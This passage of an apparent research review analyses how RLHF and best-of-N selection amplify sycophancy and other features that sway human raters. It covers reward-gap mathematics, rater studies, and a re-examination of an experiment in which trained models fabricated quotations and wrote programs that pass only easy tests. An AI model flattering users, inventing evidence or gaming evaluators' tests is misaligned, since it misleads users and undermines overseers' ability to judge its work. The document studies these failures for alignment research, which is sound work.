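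| Weight on quality, a | Weight on the swaying feature, b | Correlation of Q and M | Change in quality | Change in the swaying feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.44 | +0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | +1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.39 | +1.17 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.32 | 0 |

In the first case, the filter makes the answers much better, even though it also selects for the swaying feature. A developer who measured only M would see it rise and might mistakenly conclude that selection had gone wrong.

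The second case differs only in that the rater can barely perceive quality, perhaps because there is no time to check the answer. The rater's susceptibility to M, b, is still 0.5, but M now rises by 1.24. Because quality contributes so little, M accounts for more of the difference between winners and losers. Helping raters see quality can therefore reduce selection for a swaying feature even if they remain just as susceptible to it.

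Quality falls only in the third case, where answers with more of the swaying feature tend to be worse. This might happen if a language model writes most smoothly when it is making things up. The rater still gives quality a positive weight, but an answer with low approval is now more likely to be good. In this model, quality falls whenever a plus b times the correlation is negative. It falls further when more answers are drawn, and with 100 answers instead of 16 it would fall by 0.55.

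In the last case raters are as easily swayed as before, but the swaying feature does not become more common. Raters can see quality well, and the feature loses exactly as much approval through its association with bad answers as it gains by swaying them. This is the reverse of the arithmetic experiment, where a trait spread without swaying anyone.

### Where the calculation stops

Selection alone cannot spread a feature that no answer has, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Soubki and colleagues confirm this in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A very rare feature also stays rare after a single round of best-of-N, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. If one answer in a million uses an unusually effective form of flattery, best-of-16 will return such an answer at most 16 times in a million.

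That protection weakens when developers train on the winners and then sample again. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that always wins, and each round of training reproduces the winners' distribution perfectly. Three rounds of best-of-16 would take the feature from 0.1% to 1.6%, then to 23%, then to 98%. Repeated rounds also make rare combinations of features more common. If two kinds of flattery occur independently, each in one answer in a thousand, only one answer in a million will contain both. Once each occurs in 30% of answers, 9% will contain both, and selection can act on the combination.

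Training also changes answers that nobody has scored. For example, an assured tone can spread to questions on which the model lacks knowledge. The Price equation still describes the total change correctly because it calculates w from the actual changes in the answers' probabilities. The theorem of Shapira and colleagues calculates w from the reward alone, so it can miss changes caused by this generalisation.

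Rare but extreme scores can also reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. The following example comes from Shapira and colleagues, with the two groups swapped to make the danger clearer. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user's mistake and always score 1. The other half agree with the mistake, and of these 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. The agreeing answers average only 0.05, and a tilt strength of 0.5 reduces their share from 50% to 40%. At a strength of 2, however, the few that score 5 raise the share to 97%. Best-of-N behaves in the same way. The user gets an agreeing answer about 8% of the time with 16 draws, but 99% of the time with 1,000. A developer who tested only modest optimisation would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

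How worrying this is depends on how often extreme scores occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed (roughly, enormous errors are not very rare), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base policy and staying very close to it. The usual penalty for moving away from the base policy would not rule these policies out. The open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, though the evidence from one set of random texts was ambiguous. Even a deliberate search for high-scoring texts found none that scored high enough to exploit without moving far from the base policy.

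This is reassuring about the most dramatic failure, but less so about outputs that sway raters. With light tails, Kwa and colleagues can guarantee that usefulness keeps growing as the penalty is relaxed, but only if the error is independent of usefulness, and they think this condition fails in practice. It fails in the third case in the table, where quality falls even though every quantity has a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

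### From raters' choices to a reward gap

So far the rewards have been taken as given, but Shapira and colleagues also work out when human comparisons would produce a reward gap in favour of agreement. For a user who has signalled a false belief, they compare answers that endorse it with answers that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. If the Bradley–Terry model fits people's choices, the average log-odds equals the mean reward gap that an ideal reward model would learn.

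A win rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is slightly lower for agreement on average. Strong optimisation could still favour the better-made 90%, which score above the corrections. To predict what training will do, a developer needs the distribution of scores within each group as well as the win rate.

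Raters seem to have some preference for agreement, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why they might prefer an answer that endorses something false. A rater may find the agreeable answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the false belief and so think the answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds any belief the prompt sincerely expresses, whereas an independent rater may not.

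From this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that "author-coupled" feedback, given by the person who wrote the prompt, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than feedback from independent raters. This is plausible and would apply to the thumbs-up data that chatbot companies collect from users, but they did not test it. A good test would have prompt authors and independent raters judge the same answers to the same prompts, because otherwise a difference between the two kinds of data could come from the kinds of questions that users ask. The test would also have to allow for what prompt authors know better than anyone else, such as what they meant.

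### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in existing reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply by asking whether it is sure. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 128 answers. They instructed it to support the user's stance in 64 of them, and to be accurate and correct any error in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

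On most prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average score, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing answers did. The share of prompts favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were not noticeably better at rewarding corrections. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous reply. Whether sycophancy rises overall also depends on the size of the score gap on each prompt and how often the base policy already agrees there.

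The researchers then tested whether these gaps predict what selection does. They divided the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative one, then applied best-of-N to answers from a different model that had not been told to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second. Some match between the gaps and these results was mathematically expected, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the winners. But the gaps came from one set of answers and the selection acted on another, so it was not obvious beforehand that the direction would carry over.

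It is harder to be sure that agreement itself earned the higher scores, because the instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer, longer or more assured. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. The rewriting methods described earlier would help to separate agreement from style. Some prompts also contain no mistake for the model to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

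The paper also compares one model before and after reinforcement learning, and finds more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the theory, but one comparison is not enough to establish that the reward gap was the cause. The best-of-N result is stronger evidence because only the selection by score changed.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward gap drives the increase, a developer can try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of RLHF without agreeing with false beliefs more often than the base policy did. They prove that exactly one policy does this, and that training finds it when the reward on prompts with a false belief becomes

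r − λ × A.

A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is log(m₁/m₀)/t, or zero if that is negative, with m₁ and m₀ now calculated for agreement. In the example where flattery rose from 5% to 51%, the same formula gives log(20.1)/3 = 1. This equals the advantage flattery had, so subtracting it keeps flattery at 5%. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the base policy already had.

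A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts, which limits agreement on average. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N then returned less sycophantic answers.

In practice, A is hard to measure because it has to come from an automatic detector, and agreement is often implicit, as when an answer accepts the premise of a loaded question or mentions only the evidence on one side. The developer must also know which prompts contain false beliefs, since a penalty applied everywhere would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. This is easy for questions with a known answer, but for the questions raters are most likely to get wrong, it may be almost as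 hard as judging quality directly.

Selection also favours flattery that the detector misses. The earlier example had flattery in 5% of answers, a reward gap of 1 and a tilt strength of 3. If the detector misses one flattering answer in ten, a penalty of 1 cancels the advantage of the flattery it catches, but the flattery it misses keeps its full advantage. Flattery then rises from 5% to 13% of answers, and the detector misses more than two-thirds of it. A developer who checked the result with the same detector would find flattery in only about 4% of answers, slightly less than the 4.5% found before training.

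## Checking which features sway raters when quality is held fixed

The calculations in the last section start from a reward gap, and the measured gaps came from reward models. Only experiments on people, or records of their choices, can show whether people themselves give extra approval to a confident tone, to agreement or to a persuasive argument. (Length and formatting can win ratings too.)

When quality is held fixed, a feature can still raise approval in different ways. It may change what the rater believes about the answer, as when a confident tone makes a wrong date seem right. It may change the rater's mood or how they feel about themselves, for example by making them proud of a poem they wrote. Or the rater may value the feature for its own sake, as some people value a joke.

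These explanations call for different responses. If raters hold false beliefs about the answers, a developer can give them more time, better sources or expert help. Those measures will do little if a rater favours an answer because they enjoy being praised, but having someone else judge it might help. If raters value the feature for itself, there may be nothing to fix. A developer who wants a pleasant assistant should count pleasantness as part of quality, in which case raters who approve of an answer because it is pleasant are responding to its quality.

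### Confident tone and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. One group of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 answers overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The instructions might have changed the true number of errors, so the researchers also checked a subset of 300 themselves.

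| Instruction to the model | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

By the researchers' count, factual errors were about twice as common in the authoritative answers as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often. (These figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more frequent.)

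This is good evidence that tone affects belief, because the crowdworkers were reporting errors rather than preferences. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so an assured tone may have worked partly by making checking seem unnecessary. The raters' self-regard is an unlikely explanation, since the product descriptions weren't about them.

How much raters like an answer could still affect whether they notice its errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, though an irrelevant answer can be just as factual. They may have seen errors because their overall impression was bad, in which case a good impression could also lead raters to overlook errors.

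The answers were also not matched pairs. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the errors in the authoritative answers may have been harder to spot. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. A cleaner test would compare two versions of one answer that contain the same error and differ only in tone.

The effect of assertiveness on overall approval is less certain than its effect on error-spotting. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply sound more assertive. The authoritative instruction raised scores only slightly. The cautious instruction produced the lowest scores, even though its answers had the fewest factual errors.

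The confidence in this experiment was produced by instruction, as it was when the hundred answers were rewritten in the earlier example, so the result does not show that confidence is a useless cue in general. Crowdworkers can also overlook a style that does help predict errors. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, but the crowdworkers reported errors at similar rates in both (4.4% and 5.1%).

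A model's stated confidence may be a poorer guide than its tone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked GPT-4 how sure it was of its answers, then questioned those answers and asked again. GPT-4 changed about a third of its answers, but its average stated confidence was 98.9% both times, so a rater can learn very little from it.

### Agreement in records of people's choices

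Sharma and colleagues also looked for the features that predict which answer people choose. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the crowdworkers' choices, using α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ as the difference in scores. Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are alike. Each α is that feature's fitted weight. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

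With the other features held equal, a single feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Truthful answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs both did better. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis, which gives some support to Hosking's result from a separate dataset. A six-point shift from an even split gives a preference of 56% to 44%, about the size of the preference that raised flattery from 5% to 9% of answers in the last section's example.

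The analysis holds equal only the features that GPT-4 labelled correctly. Suppose a user is right, one answer agrees with them, and GPT-4 misses that this answer is the more truthful one. If a rater picks that answer because it is more truthful, the choice will look like a preference for agreement in the data.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a validation test on 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The researchers then subtracted how often the less agreeable answer was preferred from how often the more agreeable one was.

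| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment collects judgments from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

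Much of this preference is for answers that agree with people who are right, which is part of a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. That conclusion is fair for the averages, and Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. But the +23.4 in Chatbot Arena is large, and it occurs where agreement does the most harm.

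Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users comparing answers in their own conversations, so the figure fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more lenient towards agreement when it is with themselves. This support is weak, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on it may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. That link would resemble the one with the keyword "AI" in the earlier experiment. Records of choices also don't show why raters chose as they did, so we need experiments to find out.

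### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, each participant imagined being someone in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

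Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title that, for the imagined conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the approving reply and then rewrote it in its own style to follow the readers' argument. For the live chats, they instructed it to treat the user's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

Participants rated the approving replies higher for quality in every experiment, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined conflicts and by 0.46 for the real ones. If we accept the Reddit readers' verdict, the approving reply to an imagined conflict was the worse advice, so quality cannot explain its higher rating. Friendliness does not explain it either, since one experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and this made no significant difference to the quality ratings.

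The study compared a chatbot that approved with one that condemned, and had no neutral version, so we cannot tell whether people reward approval or punish blame. Cheng and colleagues left out the neutral version because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approving.

Participants also judged themselves more in the right after an approving reply, by 2.07 and 1.55 points for the imagined conflicts and 1.03 points for their own. People who think they were right will naturally find an approving reply more accurate, but people also like to hear that they were right. Because participants gave both ratings after reading the reply, the experiments don't show whether the change in belief or the higher rating of the reply came first.

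Two details favour the belief explanation. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, and approval raised quality ratings at least as much for imaginary faults, where little self-regard is at stake, as for real ones. The second comparison is only suggestive, because the live chats also differed in length and in the kind of conflict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one given the same instructions about tone. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher on esteem, meaning validation and recognition of strengths (d = 0.73, where d is the gap between the two averages divided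 by the standard deviation), and on emotional support (d = 0.54). Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly (d = 0.07).

In another study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

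So agreement can win people over without convincing them that they have received better information. This suggests that it appeals to them more through mood, self-regard or enjoying being understood than through belief. The question isn't settled, because in a three-week study with 1,364 people, participants also found the sycophantic chatbot's conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice. It is also hard to tell whether people who like such an answer are responding to its quality or being swayed. A person who comes for comfort and gets it has received a good answer in one sense, but may still have received bad advice about whether to apologise.

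More flattery does not always raise approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini. Participants talked either to the ordinary model or to one of three versions, which were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable or to be strongly agreeable. On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary model by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model.

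The ordinary model was already agreeable, matching users' stated views 72–80% of the time in separate tests where 50% would be neutral. Approval may level off near that rate, and selection would then do little to make such a model more agreeable. But each version had only about 50 participants, so the study could easily have missed a preference as slight as the one Sharma and colleagues measured. Naveed and Fain also say that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement.

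### Well-argued falsehoods

To test whether persuasive argument sways raters, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers had a language model write 4,096 subtly deceptive arguments for the false claim and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The language model also wrote a response explaining why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 choices.

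The crowdworkers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, a language model, gave to the misconception being true. Only the false answers had been selected from 4,096 attempts, so this was a stress test, and ordinary answers would probably mislead fewer people.

The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so when they preferred an answer that agreed with the user, it was probably not because the answer flattered them. Sharma and colleagues also found that persuasive writing succeeded more often when the claim was harder to see through. This suggests that the writing changed raters' beliefs, which should be easier when they know less. Raters who merely enjoyed persuasive writing should have enjoyed it about as much whether the claim was easy or hard to see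 through.

However, some raters may already have held the misconception. A person who thinks that carrots improve night vision may choose the answer that agrees, even if it is badly argued. Researchers could separate these cases from persuasion by asking raters beforehand what they believe, or by pairing each false claim with both a plain and a persuasive argument. Trials of AI persuasion often measure beliefs before and after, but they study changes in opinion rather than ratings.

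In the study, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions; no people made that comparison. This figure has little to do with framing, because a denial without reasons is a poor answer even when it is correct. The reward model scored the falsehood above the full refutation for 45% of the hardest misconceptions, which is a better measure because both answers gave an argument.

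### When people notice the flattery

Some raters prefer to be challenged. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 study of trust in agreeable chatbots, 13 participants said they appreciated an agent that raised other viewpoints while acknowledging theirs. One said that people tend not to take a "yes man" seriously. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, though other users welcomed the support.

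People can recognise flattery when a researcher asks them to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than milder ones (d = 2.32). People seem to notice less when they are busy with something else. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 participants solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most could not tell them apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting or depth of explanation.

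If flattery loses its appeal when people spot it, raters' dislike of it gives only partial protection, because subtler flattery will still win comparisons. In the same way, selection favoured the flattery that an automatic detector missed.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

People are often wrong about their own reasons, so asking raters why they preferred an answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, may not reveal what swayed them. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists secretly swap what a person chose for what they rejected, and many people then explain why they chose the option they had rejected.

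In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice on a second page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. The answer they had chosen was no longer on the screen.

Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". However, some justifications fitted the original answer, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

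Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences while giving them. The experiment is consistent with that, but some participants may have had good reasons for their first choice and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Others may have believed what the page showed rather than what they remembered. Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment does not show that the answers swayed anyone.

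It does show that a rater's explanation is weak evidence about what moved them, and that asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would catch few mistakes. Wu also trained reward models on labels swapped at random. Swapping half the labels, which left only noise, raised the correlation between one model's scores and answer length from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model can therefore come to favour long answers even when the labels are unrelated to length.

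### Raters under strain

Working conditions may also affect a rater's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label data under stressful or distressing conditions may prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer quick and strong validation. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer's score depends on the rater's state as well as on the answer. The reward model learns from the average over raters' states. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing answer half the time, strained raters choose it 60% of the time, and half the raters are under strain. Raters overall will then choose the soothing answer 55% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the extra five percentage points.

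The strain on raters raises their approval of one kind of answer over another, so selection can favour that kind even though the answers do not cause the strain. Checking whether raters agree with each other could miss this problem if they all work under the same conditions.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who rank ordinary answers. A simple first test would be to give the same raters the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift, in random order.

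### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment could use pairs of equally good answers that differ in one feature, such as praise for the user, instead of relying on raters' accounts of themselves. Researchers could vary whether the rater is the user or a bystander, and whether the rater learns the relevant facts beforehand.

| Rater | Knows the facts? | What could explain a preference for the feature |
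|---|---|---|
| User | No | Belief, self-regard or liking it for itself |
| User | Yes | Self-regard or liking it for itself |
| Bystander | No | Belief or liking it for itself |
| Bystander | Yes | Liking it for itself |

If the preference disappears when raters know the facts, the feature was swaying them through false beliefs. If the user and a bystander both know the facts and only the user has the preference, self-regard is the more likely cause. Both need to know the facts because a bystander may not share the user's false beliefs. A cheerful answer can lift a bystander's mood too, so the researchers would also have to measure mood.

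The studies above used parts of this design. Hosking and colleagues measured belief through reported errors, Sharma and colleagues used bystanders, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured esteem. The full design would work best for factual questions. The explanations will be much harder to separate for personal advice, such as whether to apologise to a sister, because nobody can give the rater a correct answer.

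## Judging the experiment on RLHF and misled raters

People give some answers more approval than their quality deserves, but that doesn't establish whether ordinary training exploits the tendency. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and reported that training for approval made wrong answers harder for people to catch. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and later work still builds on it. For example, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats it as the closest earlier result. But a re-examination has found faults in the set-up that change what the experiment can show.

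Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They contrast it with "I-Sophistry", in which researchers intentionally induce misleading behaviour through the prompt, the training data or the reward. The persuasive falsehoods in the last section were intended, since Sharma and colleagues had asked a model for deceptive arguments. Much of the later dispute is about which kind Wen's experiment produced.

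### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average somewhat under 4,000 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. Each problem comes with an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

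The researchers started from two open models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and Deepseek-Coder for the programs. Both first learned to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning then optimised them against one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for questions.** This reward model learned from people's judgments of answers to QuALITY questions and the arguments for them.
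- **General reward for questions.** This reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- **Reward for programs.** A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The third reward was based on how people evaluated programs, because there were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness (0.49). The programming reward was therefore a fairly good stand-in for approval, and a failure there would come mainly from the gap between approval and quality.

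Human raters joined the experiment after the model had been trained. For the questions, 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, for 250 problems per task. They earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

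Three minutes is very little time for a QuALITY passage, because someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of it. Even before reinforcement learning, the readers were wrong 41–43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### More approval with little change in accuracy

Approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Mistaken verdicts, before | Mistaken verdicts, after |
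|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, questions | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Task-specific, questions | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Two easiest tests, programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of wrong outputs that people approved, known as the false positive rate, is the most direct evidence that the outputs swayed them. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of correct answers cannot explain the rise. (One wrong program may still be closer to working than another.)

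This rate also makes the effect look larger than the change in overall approval does. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers should have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but it rose by 9.4 and 6.0. Either people became less willing to approve correct answers, or they were unusually easy to mislead about the problems that both versions got wrong.

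Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not explain the results. The evaluators did not make less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was 0.049, than for the questions, where it was 0.003 under both rewards.

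### How the outputs changed

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the model defended the wrong option before training with general remarks about publishers' costs, and after training with what looked like quotations, including named researchers and figures in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the trained model, citing the statistics. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one option and ended up supporting the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to see.

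The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests an evaluator typically wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, against 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests, which were a weaker check than reading it.

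None of this requires knowledge of the evaluators. The reward favoured programs that pass easy tests, which are the kind people write. A program that handles simple inputs will pass other people's simple tests even if the model never predicted them, though Wen and colleagues suggest that models "may learn to predict and hack" human-written tests. The tangled code is harder to explain this way, because the reward ignored readability.

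### Training on true correctness

To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the outputs for a random 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. So how much reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs more convincing depends on the reward.

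The comparison is cleaner for programming, where the control only replaced two easy tests with the full set. People became more confident and better calibrated. For the questions, the control rewarded only the choice of option, not the argument for it. The arguments were therefore generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, which the study counted as disapproval. A developer would also want to know what happens when a well-informed judge rewards good arguments, which this control didn't test.

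### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on ICLR's blog track. They had intended to build on the experiment, and began by rerunning the question-answering task with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original starting model, which they downloaded, answered B in 88.5% of cases.

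The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o answered no in about 86–88% of cases. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code could have kept over eight times as much.

Neither reward model used for the questions received any of the story. Each received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, so it could score an argument on how plausible it sounded but could not check it against the story.

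These faults almost guaranteed that accuracy would stay flat. A model that answered perfectly whenever the shortened story was sufficient, in about 13% of cases, and guessed on the rest would be right 13% + 87%/2, or about 57% of the time. The original model started at about 52% and ended at about 50%. Clues in the wording of the questions might have allowed slightly higher accuracy, and training on true correctness did raise it, but there was little room for improvement. Flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether RLHF would have taught the model to read the story properly if it could have.

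The missing text complicates another of the original findings. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. They conclude that methods for detecting intended deception may fail on the unintended kind. But a model that lacks the information to tell which of its answers are wrong may have no internal signal of error for a probe to detect.

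### Accuracy after the repair

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full text of the story. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had it reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first and then justified its answer. This time reward rose along with accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%.

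Part of that rise may come from learning the format of an answer. Accuracy starts training at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and the researchers report that many early responses ended before giving an answer. But guessing could not have produced the final accuracy of 72%, so the repaired model must have been using the story.

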